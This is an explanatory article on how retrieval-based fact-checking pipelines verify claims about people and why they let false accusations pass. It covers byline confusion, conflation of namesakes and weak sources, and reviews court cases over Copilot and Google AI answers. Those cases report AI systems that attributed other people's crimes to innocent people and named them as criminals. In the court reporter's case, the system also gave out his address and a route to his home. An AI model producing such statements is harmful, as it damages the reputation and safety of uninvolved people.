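# Can retrieval-based verification catch falsehoods about real people?

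## How does a machine check a claim about a person against sources?

Retrieval-based verification is a form of automated fact-checking. A program splits a text into short claims, searches the web or a fixed collection for passages on each one, and gives the claim and the passages to a language model, called the verifier, which decides whether the passages support the claim. The whole process is called a pipeline. Researchers built the first large pipelines to check encyclopedia facts. Developers now use them to look for errors in AI-written text, including text about living people, where a wrong verdict can leave a false accusation in the text with a citation attached.

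### Origins

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset of 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote the claims from Wikipedia sentences and altered many of them, for example by negating them or swapping one entity for another. In a separate round, annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The baseline program used separate components to find documents, pick sentences from them and compare those sentences with the claim, in an order that later pipelines keep.

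Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) applied the method to text from language models in *FActScore*. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people, broke each biography into atomic claims, and measured the share that Wikipedia supported. An atomic claim is a short statement carrying one piece of information; an average ChatGPT sentence held 4.4 of them. ChatGPT's biographies scored 58%. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) showed that FActScore cannot detect when a biography blends two people with the same name, because it checks each claim on its own.

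SAFE, a checker from 2024, used web search instead of Wikipedia, which FActScore had used. It also used a separate prompt to rewrite claims, according to Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) still follows FActScore's three steps and checks each claim in a biography against five Wikipedia passages.

### One claim, step by step

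Suppose a chatbot writes this about an invented glassblower: "Nella Brandvik trained in Karsund, a small harbour town. She opened a studio there in 2011 and won the town's craft prize three years later."

The pipeline first splits this into atomic claims: Brandvik trained in Karsund; Karsund is a small harbour town; she opened a studio there in 2011; she won the town's craft prize three years later. Splitting has no natural end point. Metropolitansky and Larson show that one could keep splitting a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York until it yields the claim that California exists. Splitting can also lose a word that matters. Dropping "allegedly", for example, turns the report of an accusation into a statement of guilt. The method in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) therefore keeps negations, quantities,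 dates and expressions of possibility.

"She won the town's craft prize three years later" is useless as a search query because it doesn't name the woman, the town or the year. A second step rewrites it to stand alone: "The glassblower Nella Brandvik won the Karsund craft prize in 2014." Gunjal and Durrett (2024) say in *Molecular Facts* that the rewritten claim needs enough detail to identify one person and one event, but should include no more. Their example is Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. Her name alone may be ambiguous, but if the claim also gives her birth date and club, a source must confirm those details too, and few will. With too little detail, the wrong source can support a claim. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence that calls Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. If the pipeline shortens it to a claim that people have described Miller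 as an architect, a page about a building designer named John Miller will support it.

The next step is retrieval, the search for passages that bear on the claim. The query might be "Nella Brandvik glassblower Karsund craft prize 2014", though many systems send the claim itself. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) describes a typical arrangement. A keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the claim, while a second search converts the claim and passages into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by closeness of meaning. The program merges the two rankings, another model reorders up to 40 candidates, and no more than eight passages reach the verifier. All of these steps rank by relevance, so a passage with the right name and topic will score well even if it contradicts the claim or leaves it open.

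Some claims need several passages at once. Pavlíček and colleagues invent the example of a claim that the founder of a company called Acme was French by birth. Confirming it requires one passage that names Mira as the founder, another that gives Alder as Mira's birthplace, and a third that places Alder in France. The third shares no significant word with the claim except the country, so a single search can easily miss it.

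A search for Brandvik might return three passages. The first, from a local newspaper in June 2014, reports that the glass artist Nella Brandvik had received the Karsund craft prize that Saturday. The second, from a gallery's website, lists her among the 2013 nominees. The third, from a school's staff page, lists a chemistry teacher named Nella Brandvik.

The verifier now judges entailment, that is, whether the passage, if true, would make the claim true. The standard is that of a sensible reader, which is looser than logical proof. FEVER's annotators had to ask whether the selected sentences alone gave them strong reason to believe the claim, or stronger reason to disbelieve it. By that test, the newspaper report entails the prize claim. The gallery page does not, because a nomination one year is not evidence of a win the next, and the staff page is irrelevant. Thorne and colleagues also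 warned annotators against refuting claims too readily, and told them to choose "not enough information" when a claim could still be true. For example, a sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because a person can hold two citizenships.

Verdict labels differ between systems, but Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, reduce them to four:

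- Supported: the evidence bears the claim out.
- Refuted: the evidence contradicts it.
- Conflicting evidence: credible and directly relevant sources point both ways, and nothing settles the matter.
- Not enough information: the evidence is too thin for any other label. Wang and colleagues add that this does not imply the claim is false.

FActScore labels each relevant claim either "supported" or "not supported." It therefore gives the same label to an accusation that the sources contradict and one that no source mentions, although an editor would treat the two very differently.

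Last, the pipeline combines its verdicts. If Wikipedia or the web supports three of the four Brandvik claims, a FActScore-style calculation gives the text 75%. This method weights every claim equally, so a biography with nineteen correct details and one invented crime would score 95%. Other systems use a majority vote. *CREDENCE* (2026) splits a compound claim into parts and adopts the verdict that most of the parts received. This is meant to keep strong evidence for two parts from outweighing a contradiction of the third, but a majority rule can produce the same error. A sentence that correctly gives a person's employer and job title but falsely says they were dismissed for theft would pass, because two of its three parts are supported. The retromorphic testing method flags the whole answer if a single claim fails. That rule is safer for damaging statements, and keeping a separate verdict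 on each claim is safer still.

Whether splitting a claim into parts helps depends on the evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested splitting on rumours from Twitter, using passages that human annotators had matched to each part of a claim. Results improved when each part came with its own passages. When the researchers repeated the same evidence after every part, results did not improve and often got worse.

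### Agents that search repeatedly

Current systems are agents, in which the order of steps is less fixed because a language model chooses each step based on what it has found so far. Wang and colleagues' agent can search, open a page, or stop and give a verdict, with a limit of 30 actions. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) describes the common design as two stages, one that gathers evidence over repeated searches and another that reasons over it to produce a verdict with a justification. If the first search for Brandvik had found only the gallery page, an agent could have then searched for a list of winners.

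Extra searches are not always needed. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) describes an agent in which the verifier either gives a verdict or requests one more search. It requested more on only 16 of 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. Pavlíček and colleagues found that multi-step search used two to nine times as many model calls as a single pass, without a consistent gain when the evidence was easy to find. An agent changes which passages the verifier reads, but the verifier still has to determine what those passages establish.

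### What "supported" can hide

The verdict on Brandvik's prize is correct only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Is this the right person?
2. Does the claim follow from the passage?
3. Is the passage true?

Entity resolution means deciding whether two mentions refer to the same person. FEVER's annotators could do this more easily because they knew which Wikipedia page each claim came from. For the claim that David Beckham was with "United", they could accept a sentence about Manchester United, even though Thorne and colleagues pointed out that Wikipedia has many Uniteds, including an airline. A checker on the open web starts with only a name and whatever detail the rewriting step has preserved.

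Verifiers address the second question most directly. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) offer a simple test, which is whether a reader would agree with the statement if "According to" and the source were put in front of it. They deliberately kept this separate from factual truth and left the quality of the source to other measures. Min and colleagues similarly defined their score as support from a given source. They also assumed that the source does not contradict itself, which is reasonable for Wikipedia biographies but much less so for the web.

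The third question, whether the source is reliable, therefore matters more with web search, and a pipeline may have no step that checks this. An anonymous post that accuses a named teacher of theft entails the claim that the teacher stole. A verifier that only checks entailment will mark that claim as supported, even if it judges entailment perfectly.

### Two kinds of error, and how to weigh evidence

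A checker makes a false acceptance when it marks a false claim as supported, and a false rejection when it marks a true claim as refuted or unsupported. If it wrongly rejects the claim about Brandvik's prize, her biography loses a line. If it wrongly accepts a claim that she defrauded her customers, readers see the accusation with a source beside it, which harms someone who had no part in the exchange. Falsely rejecting a damaging claim also does harm, since readers may have good reason to know about real misconduct. But an editor can hold back a true accusation until better evidence turns up, whereas a correction may never reach everyone who read a false one.

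Some pipelines build in this preference. Pavlíček and colleagues' system replaces a verdict of "supported" with "not enough information" unless the verifier has marked at least one passage as supporting the claim with sufficient confidence. In one case, the verifier's written reasoning led to the conclusion that a claim was refuted, but its verdict was "supported". The rule kept the false claim from passing as supported, but the final answer of "not enough information" was still wrong because the retrieved evidence refuted the claim. The system gave no definite answer on 34 claims that had one, although the verifier had the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 18 of those cases, the rules had overturned a definite verdict. Akhter and colleagues nonetheless found that abstaining on part of a claim harms the final verdict less than a confident mistake does.

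Probability offers a finer measure than a label. The prior odds are how likely a claim is to be true, compared with false, before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds. Arbital's *Likelihood ratio* gives the example of two murder suspects, one with a 25% probability of using a knife and the other with a 5% probability, so a knife wound favours the first by a ratio of 5. Suppose the odds that Brandvik won the prize are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and the search finds an article five times as likely to exist if she won as if she did not. The posterior odds are then 5 to 4, or about 56%. For an accusation with prior odds of 1 to 99, the same ratio gives 5 to 99, or about 5%. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the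 odds unchanged. Likelihood ratios are a common measure of the relevance of evidence at trial, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* notes that the wider use of probability in legal proof is controversial.

A source can entail a claim but still be weak evidence for it. An article in a publication that prints every rumour it receives may entail an accusation word for word and have a likelihood ratio close to 1, because the article would probably have appeared whether or not the accusation was true.

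### Answer systems that search while they write

A pipeline of this kind usually works on a finished text. In *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, for instance, Xie and Ni (2026) take a completed news summary, extract its claims, compare them with the original article, Wikipedia and web results, and revise the claims that fail. A search-connected chatbot instead retrieves pages first and writes its answer from them, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. It too must find the right person, read the passage correctly and avoid repeating a falsehood, but it often has no separate step that checks the result.

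A system with access to search can still misread its sources. PerplexityAI, the only search-connected system in Min and colleagues' study, scored 71.5%, although it could have scored perfectly by copying the correct Wikipedia page. In one biography, it changed a baseball player's Pitcher of the Week award to Pitcher of the Year. Developers can catch this kind of error by adding a checker that compares each claim in the answer with the passages the system retrieved, as the retromorphic testing method does. But if a retrieved page contains a false accusation, an answer that repeats it will pass.

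## What false statements about people have search-connected AI systems published?

In most of the cases that have reached courts and newspapers, the sources accurately described crimes, lawsuits or business practices, but the AI system attributed them to someone who had no part in them.

Four of the cases here concern individuals: a German court reporter, an American author, a Canadian musician and a German doctor. Two more concern companies and are useful because they show in some detail what the cited pages contained. Microsoft's chatbot Copilot produced the answers about the court reporter. The rest came from Google Search, either from AI Overviews (summaries shown with ordinary search results) or from AI Mode (a feature that writes its own answers).

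The evidence varies in strength. Journalists documented the court reporter's case, but no court has ruled on it. The doctor and one of the companies won interim injunctions, which German courts can grant quickly if claimants make their facts credible, short of full proof. The author, the musician and the other company are suing Google, and their allegations remain unproven. Most explanations of how the errors arose are inferred from the answers and their sources.

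### Martin Bernklau

Bernklau reported on trials in Tübingen, Germany, for decades. In 2024 he typed his name and location into Copilot to see how it handled his articles. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, which cites the broadcaster SWR, the chatbot described him as a 54-year-old man who had confessed in court to abusing children. Other answers called him an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a man who cheated widows. Copilot also said it was regrettable that someone with such a past had a family, and it gave his full address, his phone number and, on request, a route to his home.

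The real offenders were defendants in cases that Bernklau had covered, so his name appeared at the top of articles about their crimes. The links in Copilot's answers were little help in tracing the error, because even a correct answer could come with unrelated links. *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* reports that The Decoder asked the chatbot the same question after the story broke and got a correct account of the controversy. But the linked sources included videos about the Nuremberg trials, the opening of a Hitler museum and a footballer singing the national anthem, and only the fourth linked video was Bernklau's own.

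Bernklau suspects that the system combined his court reports and cast him as the perpetrator. Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, gives a similar explanation in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). He argues that Bernklau's name appeared so often near words for crimes in the model's training text that those words became the most likely to follow it. Both explanations are inferences. Thorne's is about training, but retrieval could also have caused the error, because a search that returned Bernklau's articles would have given the model the same name and crimes.

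Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but the Tübingen prosecutors declined to press charges because no real person had written the accusations. After a Bavarian data protection official contacted Microsoft, the false answers disappeared but came back a few days later. Microsoft eventually set up a fixed reply that describes the error and clears Bernklau, Nieman Lab reports. That reply protects only Bernklau, whose case made the news. According to heise online, OpenAI holds that blocking data about a complainant would affect everything about the person, including true statements. For a journalist, this would remove his published work from the answers along with the slander.

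### James Keene

Keene is an author and television producer who describes himself as a former FBI operative. The television series *Black Bird* dramatised his story of helping the FBI against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer.

Keene is suing Google for defamation in a federal court in Illinois. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarises the amended complaint, which he filed on 14 October 2026. It alleges that in late May 2025 Google's answers said Keene was serving life without parole, "according to Wikipedia", and later said he had murdered three women. When someone asked about his net worth, Google allegedly answered that the name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity with a known net worth." In June 2026 Google allegedly said he was in Butner, North Carolina, still serving a life sentence.

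In the complaint, Keene denies that the Wikipedia article contained the statement about a life sentence. If that is correct, a checker could have caught the error by reading that one page, without deciding whether Wikipedia is reliable. Accounts of Keene's life also describe Hall, so the system most likely gave Keene a sentence and crimes associated with Hall. This is an inference; the only explanation in Bot Mutiny's summary comes from an alleged private apology, in which Google attributed the statements to an unknown error by its AI platform.

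Later answers were closer to ordinary biography and harder to check. One from 28 September 2026 allegedly contained the claim that Keene was sentenced in 1996 to ten years for "a marijuana and weapons conspiracy". Keene says he never sold guns and was never charged with a weapons crime. A checker would have to verify the marijuana and weapons parts separately to catch this, since a source that mentions only marijuana supports half of the phrase.

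Keene says he complained to Google on 27 and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that false answers continued to appear for well over a year. The court treats him as a limited public figure, so he must prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. These dated complaints are his main evidence of what Google knew.

Google told the court in a January brief that ordinary users would not believe AI Overviews convey facts, given the disclaimers that come with them, according to *Google* (2026), from the legal news service Mealey's. In September Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case go ahead. He found it a disputed question of fact whether a disclaimer had appeared, Bot Mutiny reports. The ruling only allows Keene to try to prove his case. A Delaware judge made a similar decision in July about Robby Starbuck's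 suit over answers from Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

### Ashley MacIsaac and a doctor in Germany

MacIsaac, a Canadian musician, alleges that an AI Overview falsely said he had been convicted of sexual offences and was on Canada's sex-offender registry. In his Ontario lawsuit, he attributes the error to confusion with another person who has the same surname, according to techhelp.ca's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*. If so, a page about the convictions could have been accurate, and the error would be in applying it to MacIsaac instead of the other man.

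MacIsaac says he found out only after a First Nation had cancelled one of his concerts, so he could not have complained in time to prevent that loss. He filed his claim in February 2026 and is seeking $1.5 million. No court has tested the allegations.

A German court has already acted in a similar case. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a doctor who was chief physician and professor at a university hospital until the end of June 2026. On 28 August a colleague alerted him to the answer Google's AI Mode gave to a search for his name and "Freistellung", German for release from one's duties. The answer wrongly attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment court cases, all of which concerned another former university professor.

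The query may have contributed to the error. The doctor had left his post, but a search for his name with "Freistellung" would tend to favour pages about professors whose universities had suspended them. A system that assumed every retrieved page was about the doctor could then attribute another professor's conviction to him. Pfitzer does not trace the error through the system, so this too is an inference.

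The doctor wrote to Google the same day, explained the mix-up and asked it to remove the text. Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on 15 September had no effect either, and searches with other terms brought up similar texts. The regional court in Aachen then issued an interim injunction against Google, as Schebitz (2026) also reports in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*.

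### Two company cases: Wolf River Electric and the Munich publishers

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, alleges that a Google AI Overview described it as the target of a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other companies, which dealt in solar finance. According to techhelp.ca, Wolf River's complaint lists four sources that Google cited for the claim, none of which supported it. One, a *Star Tribune* article, mentioned Wolf River but didn't identify it as a defendant.

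That article named the company and dealt with the right subject, so the system may have mistaken the mention for an accusation. Wolf River says it lost several contracts because of the answer, including a $150,000 project that a customer cancelled after seeing it. The company is seeking between $110 million and $210 million, and its allegations are also unproven.

techhelp.ca cites a May 2026 preprint that compared 98,020 factual claims in AI Overviews with the pages cited for them. About 11% of the claims lacked support. Of all the claims, 4.1% conflicted with the cited material, and another 7% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve. Some of that text was incomplete, so the 7% figure may be too high. The sample covers factual claims in general, and the rate for damaging claims about people could be quite different.

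The Munich case has the fullest public record. The claimants were a publishing house with twelve imprints and its subsidiary, which mainly publishes books and magazines on technology and history. The judgment of 28 May 2026 by LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, concerns two searches from that January. Each combined the name of the publisher's online shop with "Betrugsmasche" (fraud scheme), a word that Google's autocomplete suggested. Both AI Overviews began with "Yes". One described the business as known for dubious practices, and the other reported signs of fraud. They then described the supposed scheme, including subscription traps and demands for money that customers had already paid, and advised readers how to respond.

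The first source cited for both texts was a law firm's warning about a different business, and it did not mention the publishers. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies named in the answers. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the publishers submitted a sworn statement from the German publishers' and booksellers' association that no such connection existed. Google offered no substantiated reply, so the court treated the connection as untrue for the purposes of the case.

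The court found that a passage about bills for phone calls that had never taken place was recognisably based on the law firm's article, a firmer conclusion about an accusation's origin than outsiders can usually reach. It is less certain why the system applied that article to the publishers. As in the doctor's case, the query already contained the accusation. A search for "fraud scheme" will find pages about fraud, and an answer that opens with "Yes" affirms the accusation before presenting any evidence.

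Google also argued that some of the criticism was true, citing reviews in which customers complained of undelivered subscriptions, unjustified reminders and unfriendly service. The court found that these customers were unhappy with service and orders, but that their reviews did not show that anyone had unknowingly signed up for a subscription. It also found that posts by unknown users could not establish that the factual accusations were correct, because review sites do not check whether posts are true.

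The court assigned the burden of proof according to how much harm a claim could do. Google had to credibly show that factual claims that could seriously damage the publishers' reputation were true, and it failed. For the milder claim that the publishers worked with a debt collector, the publishers had to credibly show that it was false. They did not, so they lost on that point. A verification pipeline could follow the same principle by demanding stronger evidence for claims that would do more harm if false.

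The publishers' lawyer wrote to Google by letter and email on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the publishers to an online form, which they used. On 10 February, a search produced a text similar in its main points. Google asked for more information on 24 February. Later answers to the same kind of query improved and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business.

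Google argued that this improvement removed any need for an injunction. The court disagreed because Google had not given a binding undertaking and could not rule out that its algorithms would repeat the old statements. Bernklau's experience shows that this worry is reasonable. A newspaper's correction changes the article for all later readers, but an AI system can repeat a false statement even after it has answered correctly.

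### Why the links did not excuse Google

Google's central defence in Munich was that sensible users could see from the links that the summary was based on other people's pages. It argued that these users also knew not to trust AI-generated text blindly and could open the links to check it.

LG München I rejected this on several grounds. One was that the claimed connection between the publishers and the dubious companies appeared on none of the linked pages, so Google could not present it as somebody else's statement. The court held that the AI Overview was Google's own content.

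The court then assumed that users could discover the error by reading the sources, but held that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers. Some people read only the front page, so a more careful article inside does not make up for a false headline that makes a complete statement by itself. The AI Overviews also made complete statements, and they gave no sign that they might be unreliable, so users generally had no reason to look further. The judges added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check every link.

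Germany's Federal Court of Justice had earlier ruled that a search engine need act only after someone points out an obvious violation, because it cannot be expected to investigate pages written by strangers. The Munich court saw no such obstacle for Google, which could compare its own summary with the pages behind it without contacting anyone. The judges did not decide whether the duty to check begins only after the affected person complains, since the publishers had complained twice. They refused to limit the duty to obvious violations, and found that Google had not made the comparison even after the complaints.

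They were also concerned that if Google were liable only in obvious cases, there might be nobody to hold responsible for the statement. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, because those websites had never made the accusation.

The comparison the court had in mind is essentially the entailment check, the central step in a verification pipeline. It would have worked well in the Munich case, where the first source did not mention the publishers. It would probably also have caught the statements about Keene and Wolf River, if their accounts of the cited sources are accurate. The doctor's case is harder because a page about the other professor may well report a conviction, and a verifier that treats the page as being about the doctor will mark the accusation as supported.

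Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the Munich falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability highly unusual. PPC Land reports that a Frankfurt court had earlier accepted in principle that an incorrect AI Overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the claim because the summary was not false.

Google disputes the Munich ruling. A spokesperson told Reuters that the case concerns "specific and narrow errors", not the basic way AI Overviews display web content (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). The company also maintains that the vast majority of its overviews are accurate (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). Even if that is true, it would not help the people described in the inaccurate ones. Google announced in June that it would appeal the judgment, which was not yet final. News outlets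 have reported no appeal decision since.

### The cases by type of error

The error types overlap. When a system attributes a fact about one person to another, often none of the pages it cites will contain the resulting statement. The table therefore lists the main error first and adds a second where the evidence suggests one.

| Case | Type of error | What the sources contained | Standing of the evidence |
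|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Bernklau | Misattribution | His reports on crimes by other people | Documented by journalists; cause inferred |
| James Keene | Statement not in the cited source; probably misattribution | A Wikipedia article that, he says, mentions no life sentence for him | Alleged; link to Larry Hall inferred |
| Ashley MacIsaac | Conflation | Allegedly, convictions of another person with the same surname | Alleged |
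| Doctor in the Aachen case | Conflation | Events concerning another former professor | Interim injunction; cause inferred |
| Wolf River Electric (company) | Misattribution; statement not in the cited sources | A lawsuit against other companies, and an article that mentioned Wolf River without naming it as a defendant | Alleged |
| Munich publishers (companies) | Conflation; connection found in no source | A warning about a different business | Interim injunction; not final in June 2026 |

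## Why can a document that merely mentions a person pass as evidence against them?

An article about a crime usually names several people who did not commit it, such as the victim, the witnesses, the lawyers and the reporter. Martin Bernklau's byline appeared on articles about other people's crimes, and accounts of James Keene's life also describe Larry Hall's life. When a pipeline checks a false accusation against such a person, it will tend to retrieve these articles because no page matches the accusation better. The verifier will then reject the accusation only if it correctly identifies who did what.

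An invented example shows how that can go wrong. A chatbot has written that "Mara Lindt was convicted of theft". Lindt is a court reporter with no criminal record, and the pipeline finds this article:

> Warehouse manager convicted of theft
>
> By Mara Lindt
>
> A court found a former warehouse manager guilty on Tuesday of stealing furniture worth €40,000.
>
> Paul Ost, 46, had denied the charge. Judge Vera Holm said he had abused his employer's trust.

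A human reader sees at once that Ost is the thief and Lindt is the author. A pipeline can lose that distinction when it searches, splits the article into passages, resolves pronouns, or compares the text with the claim.

### Search rewards the name and the crime

A keyword search would rank this article highly because it contains every significant word of the claim. Experiments suggest that a search by closeness of meaning, which should do better, often gives too little weight to the large difference between reporting on a theft trial and being convicted in one.

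In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) gave several retrievers (the models that rank passages) pairs of documents that differed in one respect. The retrievers ranked documents higher when they were short, mentioned the queried name early, repeated it or matched its spelling exactly. The researchers then combined these features in a document that repeated the name but had no answer, and paired it with one that contained the answer in the middle of unrelated text. Even the best retrievers ranked the document with the answer higher less than 10% of the time. A byline gives a page some of the same advantages, because it puts the reporter's full name, correctly spelled, at the top. Ost's name gives the page no such advantage, because the claim does not contain it.

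A retriever may also rank passages higher when they contain the answer its underlying language model already predicts. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested this with artificial sentences. For a question about Mukul Roy's citizenship, the retriever had to rank "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria" against "Mukul Roy died in India". The first sentence addresses the question but names a country the model doesn't predict. The second names the predicted country but is about his death, so it should rank lower. Across many such pairs, eight retrievers ranked the sentence about the wrong subject higher in 36.6% to 65.0% of cases, and did so more often when the model's prediction was stronger.

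Those rates apply only to cases where the model already favoured the expected answer, and ordinary searches may go wrong less often. Still, a retriever can rank a document highly because it contains the right name and noun, even if the relation between them is wrong. Lindt's name appears beside "theft" in years of court reports. A retriever trained on those reports could rank an article she wrote about a theft above a page about her own record.

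Part of the reason may be how language models represent sentences. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" with a passive version that meant the same and with a version in which the two people swapped places. In four older models, the similarity between the internal representations of whole sentences followed grammatical structure and did not reflect who had saved whom. People's similarity ratings differed from this pattern.

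Some attention heads, the parts of a model that relate words to one another, did capture the roles, but this information had little influence on the overall representation. Meaning-based search also compares representations of whole passages, so it could lose the same distinction, although the models in this study were not retrievers.

### Cutting up the article can remove the culprit

The full text of Lindt's article is good evidence of who stole the furniture, so retrieving it is not in itself a mistake. But many pipelines give the verifier only selected passages. Suppose the program splits the article after the first paragraph. The first passage contains the headline, Lindt's byline and the guilty verdict against an unnamed manager. The second contains Ost's name, but not "Lindt", "convicted" or "theft". A search for the claim will rank the first passage well above the second. If the verifier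 receives only the first, Lindt's is the only name that appears with the conviction.

Text extraction can make the passage more misleading. If the program drops the line breaks and the word "By", the passage begins "Warehouse manager convicted of theft Mara Lindt", as though Lindt were the manager. According to *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for finding errors in summaries of novels, the underlying problem is that standard retrieval picks each chunk separately by its similarity to the query, so the chunks may lack the narrative that connected them.

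Readers often need that narrative to tell whom a pronoun refers to. A later passage in the article might begin, "He had worked there for eleven years and took the furniture at night." The verifier must identify "he" without Ost's name, which is in another passage. A pipeline that adds the page's title and author to each passage to restore context would supply Lindt's name and still omit Ost's. The word "he" might indicate that the passage isn't about Lindt, but "the 46-year-old" would not, and neither would rule out a male reporter such as Bernklau.

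Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) tested mistakes of this kind in *InFi-Check*. They took accurate short texts based on news and encyclopedia articles and inserted errors of known types. For one type, they swapped pronouns or merged two sentences to attribute two people's actions to one person. For example, merging "Lindt covered the trial" and "Ost was convicted of theft" would produce "Lindt covered the trial and was convicted of theft".

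The models had to name the type of error in each text. Without an example to follow, GPT-5 identified 42% of the pronoun and merger errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 38% and DeepSeek-V3.2 9%. These figures do not measure how many errors would have passed as true, because a model that noticed an error but named the wrong type got no credit. Two smaller models trained on such errors identified 95% and 100% of them, and about 90% when a different model had written the errors.

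### The verifier may match words instead of roles

A verifier with the whole article can still go wrong if it relies on shared words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) showed this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* with HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose such shortcuts. For example, "The judge called the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer called the judge", although both sentences use the same words. BERT, a leading model at the time, got every such pair wrong.

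The training data had few examples from which the model could learn the difference between shared words and entailment. In 2,158 of the training pairs, the first sentence contained all the words of the second and entailed it. In only 261 pairs did it contain all the words without entailing the second. A model that assumed shared words meant entailment would therefore have been right about most of these pairs.

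HANS also tested sentences that contain a false conclusion as an unbroken string of words. For example, the last six words of "The man who threatened Mara Lindt was convicted of theft" form the claim about Lindt. A third group had the conclusion inside a larger sentence that did not assert it, as in "If Mara Lindt was convicted of theft, she would lose her job".

BERT is out of date, and McCoy and colleagues found that adding HANS-like examples to the training data reduced these errors. But in *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) report that newer models take a subtler shortcut, checking the most prominent part of a claim and accepting the whole claim if the evidence supports that part. The researchers wrote claims about clinical trials, tables and charts in which the prominent part was correct but a less obvious part was false. Finding the false part usually required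 combining several pieces of evidence.

All eight commercial models rejected a smaller share of these claims than of ordinary false ones. GPT-5.4's rejection rate on clinical trials fell from 94.1% to 88.7%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash's on charts fell from 87.3% to 60.6%. Giving the models the relevant facts as a separate list did not consistently help. Accuracy rose when the researchers also explained how the facts fitted together, so the models' main difficulty was combining them.

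The Lindt claim has a similar structure. The article confirms the claim's prominent part, that a court convicted someone of theft. To see that this person was Ost, the verifier must connect the unnamed manager in the first paragraph with the name in the second. This is an analogy, since Liu and colleagues tested scientific claims, not accusations.

### Witnesses, accusations, denials and quotations

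A reporter's byline is only one of many ways a person's name can appear in a document about a crime. Each sentence below connects Lindt with a theft or a theft case, but none supports the claim that she was convicted of theft.

| Sentence in a source | What it establishes about Lindt |
|---|---|
| "Mara Lindt testified that she saw Ost load the stolen furniture." | She was a witness |
| "Ost also stole Mara Lindt's laptop." | She was a victim |
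| "Mara Lindt defended Ost on the theft charge." | She was his lawyer |
| "Inspector Mara Lindt arrested Ost for theft." | She investigated the crime |
| "Prosecutors accuse Mara Lindt of theft." | She faces an accusation that no court has upheld |
| "Mara Lindt denied stealing the furniture." | She rejected an accusation |
| "'Mara Lindt is the thief,' Ost told the court." | Ost accused her |
| "Mara Lindt went on trial for theft in March." | She faced a charge; the outcome is unknown |

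For the witness, victim, lawyer and investigator, the verifier only has to connect each person with the right action. With an accusation, it must also track whether the source presents the theft as a fact or as an allegation. That information may already be missing if the splitting step dropped an "allegedly".

Bai and colleagues included a related error that turns a forecast into a fact, such as changing "The company forecast growth" to "The company grew". GPT-4.1 caught 86% of the errors in this category and GPT-5 caught 64%. The category also includes swapped verbs, so the rates for forecasts alone could be higher or lower. Changing "prosecutors accuse" to "a court convicted" is the same kind of error, but the researchers did not test accusations separately.

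Denials can mislead because they contain the accusation. A verifier that matches words will find "Lindt" and "stealing" in her denial and may overlook "denied". McCoy and colleagues point out that a model could also learn to treat any negation found only in the first sentence of a pair as a contradiction, because about half of the 261 training pairs that contradicted the word-matching rule fit that pattern. Such a model would handle "Ost was not convicted" correctly, but it could wrongly reject a true claim about his conviction because the article mentions that he did not appeal.

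A source can accurately quote a false statement. The sentence about Ost's outburst supports the claim that he called Lindt a thief, but not the claim that she stole anything. A published case about US Supreme Court justice Amy Coney Barrett shows that a verifier must also check whether the person quoted really said the words.

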